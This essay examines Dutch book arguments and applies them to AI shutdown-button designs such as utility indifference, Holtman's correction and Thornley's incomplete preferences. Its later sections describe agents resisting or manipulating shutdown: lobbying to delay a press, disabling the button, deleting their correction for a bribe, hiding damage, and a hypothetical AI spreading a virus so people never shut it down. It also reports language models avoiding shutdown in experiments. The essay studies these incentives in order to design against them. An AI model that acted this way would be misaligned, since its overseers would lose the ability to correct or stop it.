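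Incoherent prices lose an agent money only if a cunning bettor turns up. This is a problem for the simplest reading, on which the prices are irrational because of that loss. Hájek compares the situation with a trip to Venice. Staying at home rules out a painful death in Venice, but that is hardly a reason to stay at home. Whether to go depends on how likely such a death is and how much the traveller wants to go. Similarly, an agent that rightly thinks there are no cunning bettors nearby has little to fear from them, and if one does appear, the agent can decline the bets.

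Some defenders reply by considering an agent who cannot decline bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a 1976 argument by Jackson and Pargetter, in which the agent must post prices and an opponent chooses the size and direction of each bet. They argued that incoherence is irrational in this situation, and therefore also irrational for agents who are free to refuse. The encyclopedia objects that even this opponent may not take the agent's money. He might need to know a complicated logical truth to construct the Dutch book, or he might choose directions that give the agent a gain. The agent is certain to lose only if the opponent also tries to win as much as he can and makes no mistakes, and few agents ever bet on those terms.

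A defender can also answer the complaint that money isn't utility by stating the bets in units of utility. But theorists usually define utility with a result like Savage's, which shows that an agent with orderly preferences acts as if it had coherent probabilities. Hájek points out that anyone who relies on such a result already has an argument for probabilism and may not need the Dutch book argument.

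Even real harm to an agent might not show that its beliefs are at fault. Hájek repeats Christensen's story in which the Thought Police torture anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms. Violating them would be very unwise, but the torture wouldn't be evidence that the credences were a bad way to think about the world.

Judging agents by cost also picks out the wrong ones. As Hájek says, a sure loss of a penny is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. An agent that sells crash and no-crash tickets at 0.10 and 0.85 loses 0.05 on each pair, while the fund manager's bet loses the fund 9.1 on average. The argument counts against the first agent but not the manager, because his prices are coherent. We could extend the argument to expected losses, but then we would have to say whose money counts, since the manager expects to gain 0.18 from the same bet.

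### Sure gains

Incoherent prices can also make an agent richer. If an agent's fair prices are 0.15 for a crash ticket and 0.95 for a no-crash ticket, a cunning bettor will sell it both. But if a foolish or generous bettor buys both from it for 1.10, the agent pays out 1 whatever happens and gains 0.10. An agent with coherent prices can't make a sure gain by trading at exactly those prices, so if the risk of a sure loss is a reason to obey the probability axioms, the chance of a sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them. Hájek calls this the "Czech Book Argument".

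According to the encyclopedia, Hájek repairs the original argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Suppose a coherent agent has fair prices of 0.10 and 0.90. It will buy the two tickets at 0.06 and 0.84, and gain 0.10 whatever happens. So agents that obey the axioms can also make guaranteed gains, but they still can't suffer guaranteed losses, because the proof of the converse theorem also works for bets with an average result above zero.

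The repair compares the bets that agents would accept, not the bets that anyone will offer them. In the encyclopedia's example, an agent cares only about money and is surrounded by "Czech bookies", who always put it on the winning side. This agent benefits from keeping its incoherent prices, so if it is still irrational, the reason can't be that it is losing money.

### Two values for one option

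Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing. His main complaint in 1926 was that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were described, "which would be absurd". The philosopher Brian Skyrms took this to be the argument's real point, and Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, develops it. On this view, the bettor only illustrates a fault that the agent has whether or not it bets. When making choices, the agent gives the same thing two different values at the same time, which Armendt calls *divided-mind inconsistency*.

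For example, the agent that broke the third axiom priced a general recession ticket at 0.25, but priced the two narrower tickets, on a recession with and without a crash, at 0.08 and 0.12. It therefore values the same prospect at 0.25 under one description and 0.20 under the other. If it refuses to trade, it keeps its money, but its values are still inconsistent.

This also answers the objection that an agent might profit from being incoherent. Armendt accepts that a large enough reward could make the inconsistency worth having, but thinks it would still be a flaw. He adds that the flaw may be minor and doesn't make the agent crazy or blameworthy.

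The reading is less convincing when an agent misprices a single ticket. Suppose a man has not heard that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and prices a ticket on it at 0.90. The theorem is a necessary truth, so he is open to a sure loss, but he has put only one price on one claim. For simple logical truths, Armendt answers that a ticket which must pay 1 is equivalent to a gift of 1, which the agent values at 1. Hájek replies that logically equivalent sentences are still distinct, and that failing to notice the equivalence may be an omission rather than an inconsistency. This seems right about Fermat's theorem, which took centuries to prove, but it is a weaker excuse for the agent with the recession tickets, who could see at a glance that the payouts match.

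The fund manager does not have a divided mind. If he bet his own savings and valued every pound equally, he would price a crash ticket at 0.10, but he would have the fund give the same ticket away. These are different options for him because he bears the loss only on the first. His forecast of 0.10 is not a second value for the fund's ticket, since it doesn't guide what he does with the fund's money. But if the fund also employs the treasurer, who prices no-crash tickets at 0.90, the fund does put two values on one ticket. So if a fund counts as an agent, it can have a divided mind even though neither of its employees does.

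### Fair singly, fair together

The argument about the recession tickets makes two assumptions. The first, the package principle, is that the two narrow tickets are worth the same bought separately as they are as a pair. The second is that the pair is worth the same as the general ticket. An agent that values the pair and the general ticket differently has a divided mind, because it gives the same bet two values. But an agent could reject the package principle without doing this. Suppose it prices the narrow tickets at 0.08 and 0.12 singly, but prices both the pair and the general ticket at 0.25. If the bettor offers it the whole Dutch book at once, it will refuse. If he buys the ticket on a recession with a crash for 0.08 and then asks for the other, it will raise the price of that ticket to 0.17.

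Armendt replies that the usual reasons for pricing bets like this come from stating them in money. The man who won't risk his bus fare on two bets at once stands to lose his ride home as well as his money, so the dollar amounts misdescribe his bets. If we restate the bets to include everything he cares about, and he still refuses the pair because he thinks two losses together are worse than their sum, he should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet. Armendt concludes that the man is rejecting the assumption that an agent has the same betting price at any stake, which the argument needed from the beginning.

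This is a good reply to people who value a pair of bets at *less* than the sum of its parts. Armendt admits that it doesn't cover those who value the pair at more, like the agent that wants 0.25 for two tickets priced at 0.08 and 0.12. He thinks convincing examples of this are harder to find, though he mentions people who overpay for one broad insurance policy compared with two narrow ones. Without a convincing example, it is hard to see why the agent should want an extra 0.05 for the pair.

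The principle is much harder to defend when there are infinitely many bets. Hájek describes a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. For each piece, she does better by eating it, whatever she decides about the others. Yet if she eats them all, she loses the Garden, which she wants more than any amount of apple. She can therefore reasonably approve of eating each piece but refuse to eat them all. A Dutch book against someone who violates countable additivity requires infinitely many bets, so it is a weaker argument than one against someone whose prices for two tickets don't add up.

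An agent that rejects the package principle can protect itself only if it notices which bets belong together. Some of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants failed to notice this.

This defence doesn't work for the manager. He gets 20 per cent of whatever each bet adds to the fund's profit, so as long as the fund is in profit and he values every pound of his pay equally, a pair of bets is worth exactly the sum of what each bet is worth to him alone.

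### Moving the fault from prices to beliefs

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that Ramsey's reading still wrongly places the fault in the agent's preferences. Suppose someone is more confident that she will have sausages tonight than that she will have sausages or pasta. Her mistake is about dinner, and it is odd to call it a defect in her preferences among bets. It could be such a defect only if having a belief consisted at least partly in having certain preferences.

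Christensen thinks that probabilists are badly placed to claim that people always have the preferences that ought to accompany their beliefs. Probabilists warn people against being confident of P without being at least as confident of "P or Q", so they must accept that someone can have one belief without the other beliefs that ought to accompany it. It is then hard to deny that someone can have a belief without the *preferences* that ought to accompany it. Christensen also imagines agents that have beliefs about the world but no preferences at all. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", its beliefs would be faulty even though it had no prices at which it would bet.

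Christensen's own version of the argument uses bets without requiring anyone to make them. He says that, other things being equal, an agent with a credence of 2/3 in something should regard a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1 as fair, and he calls this the credence *sanctioning* the bet. If someone can work out by reasoning alone how to inflict a sure loss at certain odds, something is wrong with those odds, and so with any single set of credences that sanctions all of them. Christensen doesn't claim that this is a conclusive proof.

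The manager's beliefs pass this test. His credences sanction coherent prices of 0.10 for a crash ticket and 0.90 for a no-crash ticket. He has the fund pay 0.99 for a no-crash ticket, but other things are not equal, because his own pay in a crash is fixed.

Christensen's argument also needs the package principle, because credences might sanction each of two bets but not both together. In 2004 he therefore restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every unit of it equally. He argued that incoherent credences are defective in a simple agent, and so must be defective in everyone. The encyclopedia's objection is that a simple agent's sure loss results from its credences and preferences together, so the loss doesn't show that the credences alone are defective.

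There is also a gap between incoherent credences and incoherent prices. Wroński (2015), in *A New Way to Block a Dutch Book Argument*, imagines a friend called Alan whose credences in an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. Suppose Alan gives a crash 0.08 and no crash 0.72. For him, a crash ticket at price q has an expected value of

0.08 × (1 − q) − 0.72 × q = 0.08 − 0.80q,

which is zero when q is 0.10. By the same method, his price for a no-crash ticket is 0.90. His credences break the axioms, but his prices obey them, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. The usual argument assumes that his price must equal his credence, which follows only if the two credences already add up to 1. The encyclopedia notes that this assumption is a significant part of what the argument is meant to prove.

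Alan isn't always safe from exploitation. Suppose his credence is 1/3 that any given one of three horses will win, but only 1/2 that one of any given pair will win. His price for one horse is then (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40, and his price for a pair is 0.60. A bettor can sell him separate tickets on two horses for a total of 0.80, buy a ticket on that pair from him for 0.60, and keep 0.20.

### Judging beliefs by their accuracy

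If the fault is in the beliefs, there may be a way to show it without bets. Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) starts from a game that de Finetti and Savage used. A player receives a dollar, states a number for each of several claims, and then pays a penalty for errors. Under the Brier score, a form of the quadratic scoring rule, the penalty is the average squared difference between each number and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

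Suppose the player states 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its opposite. If the claim is true, she pays (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10. If it is false, she pays (0.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.50. If she had stated 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1, she would have paid 0.09 or 0.49, a penny less in either case.

This is still an argument about money. Joyce keeps the mathematics but treats the penalty as a measure of how far the player's beliefs are from the truth. Unlike an all-or-nothing belief, which is either right or wrong, a credence can be more or less close to the truth, and Joyce argues that a rational believer should aim for credences that are as accurate as possible. He then proves that for any credences that break the axioms, some that obey them are more accurate however the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes this kind of reasoning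 as a version of dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an option if another is better in every case. Joyce's argument applies to Christensen's agents without preferences, and to Alan, whose coherent prices protect him from bettors but don't make his credences accurate.

The result depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose one of three horses will win, and we add up the plain errors instead of squaring them. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in each horse has a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever horse wins. Someone with a credence of 0 in every horse has a total error of only 1, even though one of them must win. With squared errors, which the Brier score uses, the totals are 2/3 and 1, so the first person is more accurate. Joyce recognizes that simply choosing the Brier score would beg the question. His theorem covers every measure that satisfies a short list of conditions,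 and he defends each condition on grounds unrelated to money. A critic who prefers plain errors therefore has to reject at least one of those conditions.

The manager's credences of 0.10 and 0.90 and his acting probabilities of 0 and 1 both pass this test. Both sets obey the axioms, so no other numbers are more accurate than either set in every case. But his credences imply that the acting probabilities would make worse forecasts. He expects an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 for his credences, and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 for his acting probabilities. This would give him a reason to change his mind if he believed the acting probabilities, but he doesn't, so they are not inaccurate beliefs.

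### What coherence leaves open

Dutch book arguments require an agent's prices to be consistent with each other, but not to be accurate or to match what the agent believes. Several of the agents discussed so far have one of these properties but not another.

| Agent | Credences obey the axioms? | Prices obey the axioms? | Prices equal credences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty, who puts heads at 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
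| The farmer, who needs money in dry summers | Yes | Yes | No |
| The manager, trading for the fund | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alan, with credences of 0.08 and 0.72 | No | Yes | No |
| Someone who pays 10p for a £1 ticket on the prime factors of 82,717 | No | No | Yes |

Only the last agent is open to a Dutch book, and she may have the best excuse of the five, because she had only ten seconds to do the arithmetic. According to the encyclopedia, rationality probably doesn't require people to eliminate all such errors, since for most of us the attempt would be hopeless and counterproductive.

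Betty loses money on every fair coin, but neither a Dutch book nor Joyce's theorem counts against her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* calls probabilism a relatively weak principle and lists accuracy arguments for stronger ones, including the Principal Principle, which roughly says that a person who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to it. Betty would violate this principle if she knew that the coin was fair and kept her credence of 0.9.

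The table also shows that a gap between price and credence is not a fault in itself. The farmer has a good reason for hers and would be worse off if she closed it.

### When actions and credences part

The natural rule to apply to the manager is that an agent should maximise its expected utility according to its own credences. No Dutch book argument can establish this rule, because such an argument starts by assuming that the agent prices bets by its credences.

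The manager follows the rule if all he wants is his pay. A trustee with a fixed salary who wants the fund to do as well as possible on average could break it. Suppose he also gives a crash probability 0.10, but after several quiet years he has got used to buying no-crash tickets for the fund at 0.99. By his own credence, the fund loses 0.09 on average on each ticket, which is contrary to his aim. His mistake is in how he gets from his beliefs to his actions, since his beliefs are coherent, and so are his prices if he always bets as if a crash were impossible.

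De Finetti defines a person's credence as his betting price, so under his definition the trustee cannot make this mistake. The trustee's price means that he believes a crash is very unlikely, and he is wrong about crashes rather than careless. Christensen separates beliefs from preferences, which allows the trustee to believe one thing and bet as if he believed another.

A critic can't tell the trustee from the manager by their bets alone, because a suitable utility function would explain either man's purchases. The critic needs other evidence of what they want, such as their contracts or what they do with their own savings. Showing each man the calculation would also help. The trustee should stop buying when he sees that the fund loses 0.09 per ticket, while the manager can accept the calculation and keep buying.

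His investors still have a serious complaint that he neglects their interests, but they can't fault his reasoning. The same is true of the indifferent agent with the shutdown button.

The buyer of the two boxes is a harder case, because he wants the same thing, dollars, before and after he buys. He expects to gain at least $0.50 by the causal calculation and to lose $0.25 by the evidential one. Both calculations are ways of maximising expected utility, so telling him to maximise it won't settle whether he should buy. His critics need an argument for the evidential version. Requiring his prices to be coherent doesn't provide one, since an agent that used either calculation consistently could have coherent prices on the day of the sale.

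## Attempts to remove the bad bets

The indifferent agent with the shutdown button makes no mistake by its own standards, so its designers can't persuade it to stop staking a million paperclips against one and would have to build it differently. The 2015 correction is only one way to make an agent indifferent, but a short proof shows that no correction can always both keep the indifference and remove the bad bets, unless the agent's preferences are circular.

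### A courier between two countries

Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one will win. An agent can profit by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to which side wins. It places its bet by sending a courier with a letter to one of the two countries. The courier is an eloquent pacifist who urges that country's king to surrender, which cuts its chance of winning to 0.1. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits, and a winning bet pays 1.

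| Action | Courier visits | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Result if Northland wins | Result if Southland wins | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The designers want the agent to meet two conditions:

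- *Sensible betting*: if two actions give the event the same probability, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Indifference*: if one action has a higher expected utility than another given that the event happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.

An agent that meets the indifference condition never gives up utility in both cases just to make the event more or less likely. Together, the conditions settle four preferences:

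- NS over NN, by sensible betting, because Northland's chance is 0.1 either way and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
- SS over NS, by indifference, because SS saves the courier's fee whoever wins.
- SN over SS, by sensible betting, because Northland's chance is 0.9 either way and 0.8 is again more than 0.1.
- NN over SN, by indifference, because NN saves the fee whoever wins.

So the agent's preferences are circular: it prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. The same construction works for any utility function that assigns different values to at least some outcomes, as long as the agent can affect the event.

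An agent with consistent preferences has to break the circle somewhere. An ordinary maximiser rates NS and SN highest, so it will pay the courier's fee to make its own bet likely to win, which means it isn't indifferent. The 2015 design breaks the circle at a different point. If we substitute a Northland victory for a press, the agent considers only the results if Southland wins, so it picks SS and sends the courier to Southland with a bet on Southland that loses nine times in ten.

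The designers might demand only that the agent be indifferent between two actions whose expected utilities are equal given the event and equal given its absence, but this weaker demand brings back the original indifference condition. Suppose action A is better than action B in both cases, and let action C have A's results in each case and B's probability for the event. An agent that bets sensibly prefers C to B, and the weaker demand makes it indifferent between A and C, so it must prefer A to B. A commenter asked how anyone would construct C. The agent may have no such action available, so this part of the argument needs preferences over hypothetical actions too.

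Another commenter suggested tossing a fair coin between NS and SN. This gives each country an even chance and is worth 0.8 on average whoever wins. No action or mixture of actions is worth more than 0.8 overall, so none can beat the coin toss in both cases, and neither condition rules it out. This works well for an agent that has a coin and all four actions, but it doesn't remove the circle, and a bettor can offer the actions two at a time.

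### Charging for each step

Suppose an agent has these circular preferences and has given the courier letter NN. Before the courier leaves, a bettor offers to swap NN for NS. By sensible betting the swap is worth 0.7 to the agent, so it will pay 0.60. The bettor next offers to swap NS for SS. This saves the agent 0.1 whoever wins, so it will pay 0.05. The bettor then charges 0.60 for the swap to SN and 0.05 for the swap back to NN. The agent has paid 1.30 and is back to its original letter, so the bettor can repeat the cycle.

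Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Like a Dutch book, it guarantees the bettor a profit, and the bettor needs no opinion about the war. The agent could protect itself by foreseeing the full cycle of swaps and refusing one, but that means refusing something it prefers. Designers would do better to give it consistent preferences, though they then have to decide which condition it will break and how badly.

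### Objections to the conditions

Neither condition is obviously something a designer should want. One commenter imagined an AI that values human intelligence and can raise it either by running careful trials with people's cooperation or by releasing a virus that works sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, so if the virus scores higher, sensible betting favours it. The condition compares only how likely a press is, regardless of how the AI made it unlikely.

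I think this shows that an agent could bet sensibly and still be dangerous, which is a reason to want more than this condition. That danger doesn't justify accepting the bad bets, because an agent could refuse both to release the virus and to stake a million paperclips against one.

Another objection is that the AI should ignore worlds where the button is pressed, because its designers don't want it planning to do well in them. The reply in the discussion was that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. If someone did press it, the AI would lose the money whether or not it had made any plans.

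A harder objection to the indifference condition is that a button press can be evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent can follow a careless plan or a careful one, and the programmers press the button when they notice damage.

| Plan | Chance of a press | Value without a press | Value with a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.50 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Careful | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

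The indifference condition requires the careless plan because that plan is better both given a press and given no press. Yet the plan is much worse overall, because it so often leads to the bad case. But an agent that chose the careful plan to avoid a press would have the same reason to hide the damage from the programmers. The condition rules out both motives because it does not distinguish preventing damage from concealing it.

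### Adding a trader with accurate beliefs

In the AI with two subagents, one subagent assumes that the button stays unpressed and the other assumes that it is pressed. This AI would buy a worthless ticket on a mismatch between the button and the human who operates it. One of the proposal's authors suggested adding a third subagent that doesn't care what the AI does. This subagent would use the AI's ordinary predictive model to try to make money in a betting market inside the AI.

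In that market, the other two value the disagreement ticket at 0.01 and 0.99. The new trader knows the ticket will never pay out and will sell it to them at any price above zero. If the new trader can sell enough tickets, the internal price falls almost to zero, and an outside bettor who has to trade at that price can no longer profit.

However, the trader's winnings can depend on the button. Suppose it sells the shutdown subagent 100 tickets for 0.95 each, and each ticket pays 1 if the button is pressed. If the true probability of a press is 0.01, the trader expects to pay out 1. If the AI distracted the human and made a press impossible, the trader would pay out nothing. Unlike the other two subagents, the trader knows that the AI can affect the button. The suggestion came with no good argument either way about whether the AI would then manipulate the button.

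The designers could give the trader no say in the AI's actions, but they would then need a separate rule that makes the AI follow the market's prices when it bets. The incompatibility proof also counts against adding a trader. The original subagents each hold the outcome of the war fixed, so both prefer SS to NS and NN to SN, as indifference requires. If the trader also made the AI bet sensibly in every case, the AI's preferences would form a cycle unless it sometimes overruled a preference shared by both subagents.

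### Substituting an event the agent can't affect

The circle depends on the agent's power to change the event's probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke remove that power by making the reward depend instead on what *would* have happened if the agent had followed some default policy, which the agent's actual choices can't affect.

Their robot at the concert gave everyone wristbands so that it could sell more drinks. Suppose its reward for serving a drink depends instead on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. Only adults would, so the robot has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. This default policy does not have to be a good one. Following it would earn the robot −1 per customer on average, but it still correctly identifies which customers are adults.

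This robot doesn't need effective disbelief. Its reward counts both when the customer is an adult and when the customer is not, so it weighs the two cases by its actual credences. When a customer looks old enough, it will pay up to 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the customer is an adult.

The designers lose the ability to control the agent through the real event. For example, a button's effect on the agent's goal might depend on whether the programmers would have pressed it if the agent had sat idle all day. They would not have, because an idle agent alarms nobody. If the working agent does something alarming and they press the button, that fact doesn't change, so the agent carries on. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method can't give people this kind of control.

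Their alternative restores it with a pair of rare events that the agent can't influence and can't tell apart from the real ones. For the robot, these are "the customer is an adult and a human has checked" and "the customer is not an adult and a human has checked". The robot's reward for serving drinks counts only in these two cases. In general, once the real event becomes certain, the agent pursues the reward that the designers attached to that event.

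But a human checks only 1 customer in 100, and the reward for drinks ignores the other 99. If the reward for bets also ignores unchecked cases, the robot will again accept a bet that gains 1 if a human checks and loses 1,000 otherwise. The designers have regained control over the robot by making it act as if another possibility, that no human checks, could not happen.

### Correcting the utility at the moment of the press

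*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) tests another correction in a simulated car factory. The agent can build ten cars per time step. A petrol car earns 2 before people press a button and −2 afterwards, and an electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for a delay.

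The correction applies at the moment of the press. If x is the state of the world at that moment, the agent receives

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where V_N(x) is the reward that an agent with the normal goal could still expect from then on, and V_S(x) is the same for an agent with the goal that applies after a press. With this correction, the agent never lobbies. It builds petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards.

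The 2015 correction was based on what would have followed the action before the button press if the button had not been pressed. Holtman's correction starts from the world's actual state, so a coin that has landed tails stays tails. He simulated a gamble that doubles one step's production if it wins and produces nothing if it loses, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 correction gambled even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Holtman's agent gambled only when the chance was at least 50 per cent, and was indifferent at exactly 50 per cent.

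Holtman's agent should also refuse the sealed paperclip bet. Under the conditions of his proof, it acts before the press exactly like an agent that has the normal goal and will always keep it. Such an agent still predicts the press and expects to go on wanting paperclips afterwards, so it counts the million it would lose.

The drawback is that a bet on the press gives the agent a reason to interfere with the button. If it holds a ticket that pays when nobody presses, it gains by disabling the button. Holtman says that his correction doesn't cancel such separate incentives. In his simulations, the agent left the button alone if interfering lowered a step's production by 1 per cent, and pressed or disabled it if interfering raised production by 1 per cent. He recommends making the button difficult to tamper with, but a bettor can defeat that by offering a ticket large enough to make tampering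 worthwhile. The agent bets sensibly on the press, so, as the incompatibility proof requires, it isn't always indifferent to the press.

The agent also makes a different kind of bad bet, because it predicts the press but plans as though its goal will never change. Suppose a bettor sells it a ticket that pays ten cars if the factory builds petrol cars in the tenth step. The agent will give up several cars for the ticket, even though the ticket is worthless because the agent will have switched to electric cars by then. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent spent the sixth step building a faster petrol line instead of ten cars. The press came immediately afterwards, and the agent never used the line.

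In another simulation, the agent deleted the correction when a stranger offered it six free petrol cars in return. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the stranger had to offer about 5,000 cars. But the penalty makes the agent vulnerable to threats. It would hand over two cars, worth 4, to someone who threatened to alter its reward function, even if it thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that the threat was real.

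People still disagree about whether this agent would build machines that ignore the button. A critic proposed a test in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars after the button is pressed. The critic expected the agent to prefer the first machine. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulations, where the agent was indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable assembly lines.

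Holtman and the critic may both be right. Holtman's stoppable line stops only when the agent sends it a signal, and an agent that plans as if its goal will never change doesn't plan to send one. The critic's machine responds to the button directly. Measured by the normal goal, that machine would earn 1 less per car after the press, so the agent should prefer the machine that can't be stopped.

Holtman's remedy is a penalty for letting the world reach a state where an agent with the after-press goal could achieve too little. With this penalty, the simulated agent chose the stoppable line. The critic was less confident about this version. Holtman concedes that the penalty leaves gaps. A line that makes only petrol engines would escape it, because the after-press goal counts only finished cars.

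### Ignoring how long the agent will run

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed to what it expects if it is pressed will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The 2015 correction avoids both problems by creating an exact tie between the two expectations. In 2025 Thornley proposed removing the need for a tie by giving the agent *incomplete* preferences.

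Thornley's agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but it chooses at random between runs of different lengths, however much better one of them is. An agent with complete preferences that rated two options equally would instead prefer either one if it were slightly improved. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that his agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over how long it will run.

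To see what it would pay for a bet on its own shutdown date, suppose the shutdown will come on either Monday or Friday. The agent has to weigh the two dates somehow, and the weights can't depend on how likely each date is. Let w be the weight on Monday. If the agent pays q for a ticket that pays 1 if the shutdown comes on Monday, it values the purchase at

w × (1 − q) − (1 − w) × q = w − q.

The agent's fair price is therefore w, whatever its credence. With equal weights, it will pay up to 0.50 for a Monday ticket even when it is 99 per cent sure that the shutdown will come on Friday. A bettor who agrees with its prediction can sell the agent a ticket for 0.49 and expect to make 0.48. If the programmers then move the shutdown to Monday, he can buy Monday tickets from the agent for 0.51 and expect to make 0.48 on each.

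The agent's prices for the two dates add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it. It would also refuse to stake a million paperclips against one, because it gives the losing case a weight of one half. But the gap between its price and its credence can be much larger than the 2015 agent's. For a press with a probability of 0.01, the 2015 agent's gap was 0.01, while Thornley's agent would have a gap of 0.49 with equal weights.

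It also seems vulnerable to the trick that worked on the agent with fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it can arrange to shut down on Monday unless a lottery ticket wins, equal weights would make it value the ticket as if the ticket had a 50% chance of winning.

A bettor can also money-pump an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent has a long run, and a bettor offers to swap it for a short one. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. He then offers a slightly worse long run for the short one, and it may accept again. It will now pay him to get back the long run it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, refusing any swap that would leave it worse off than it was at the start. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past trades affect present choices in this way. For a designer, it matters more whether the agent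 will reliably stick to the plan.

Thornley and his co-authors have trained simple agents to choose at random between runs of different lengths, by rewarding them less for repeating the same length. This is some evidence that designers could produce such preferences, but it doesn't show how the agents would bet.

### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI systems perform worse. Bad bets are one form this tax could take. He also thinks the usual arguments don't establish how necessary such solutions are, because those arguments need further assumptions to show that an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were leading to a catastrophe.

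Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when told exactly how to shut themselves down.

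If a clear instruction is enough, designers have little reason to accept an agent that bets against its own predictions. But the experiment used only one harmless task. Thorstad gives this as a reason not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and it is also a reason to doubt that the experiment shows clear instructions will prevent such resistance.

He also distinguishes what an agent prefers outright from what it prefers on some condition. His dog would like to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working and also prefer to stop if its users want it to. In the discussion of the incompatibility proof, a commenter wanted AIs to have such a preference, and the reply was that the AI could then gain by influencing what its users want.

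### Partial corrections and limits on stakes

Designers who can't remove the bad bets might still limit them, for example by weakening the correction. When Holtman used only 90 per cent of his correction, the agent stopped building unstoppable lines but began to lobby a little.

The same compromise can be made for the 2015 agent by giving it only a fraction k of its correction. It then values each action at k times the indifferent agent's valuation plus (1 − k) times an ordinary maximiser's. The table shows how it values a bet that wins one paperclip if nobody presses the button, when a press has a probability of 0.01 and both of the agent's goals count paperclips. It also shows how much value the agent would give up to prevent an almost certain press, if normal operation is worth 100 and shutdown 20.

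| Share of the correction | Largest stake it will risk to win 1 | Most it will pay to prevent a press |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 0 |
| 99% | 9,999 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 999 | 8 |
| 0% | 99 | 80 |

The last row shows an agent with no correction, which bets sensibly and has a strong reason to interfere with the button. Even a 1 per cent cut in the correction limits the stake, but the limit is still about a hundred times what a sensible agent would accept. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how much the agent would lose by interfering. If it would lose at least 10 units by any way of preventing a press, an agent with 90 per cent of its correction will leave the button alone.

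Designers could also keep the whole correction and forbid bets on the button. A ban on tickets that mention the button would be easy to evade, because the indifferent agent will misprice anything correlated with a press, as the fund manager did with recession tickets. A rule against gambling would also not prevent bets made through ordinary decisions, such as the bet Holtman's agent made on its future when it built the petrol line.

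A cap on stakes doesn't require anyone to recognise which decisions are bets on the button. It has to limit the total the agent risks across all its decisions, because a bettor who can't win a million paperclips at once will make 10,000 bets for 100 each. If the agent can lose at most 100 paperclips a day and the probability of a press is 0.01, it will lose at most about 1 paperclip a day on average to bets on the press.

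If the designers enforce the cap through the agent's utility, the penalty must apply when the agent makes the bet, because the correction cancels any penalty for losing it. A penalty in U_N for exceeding the cap still counts, since the agent makes the bet whether or not a press follows. The penalty must also be larger than any prize the bettor can offer.

Keeping most of the paperclips out of the agent's control would be safer, because the agent couldn't lose them in bets. But an agent that can't commit more than 100 paperclips also can't sign an ordinary supply contract, and the designers presumably built it to do business.
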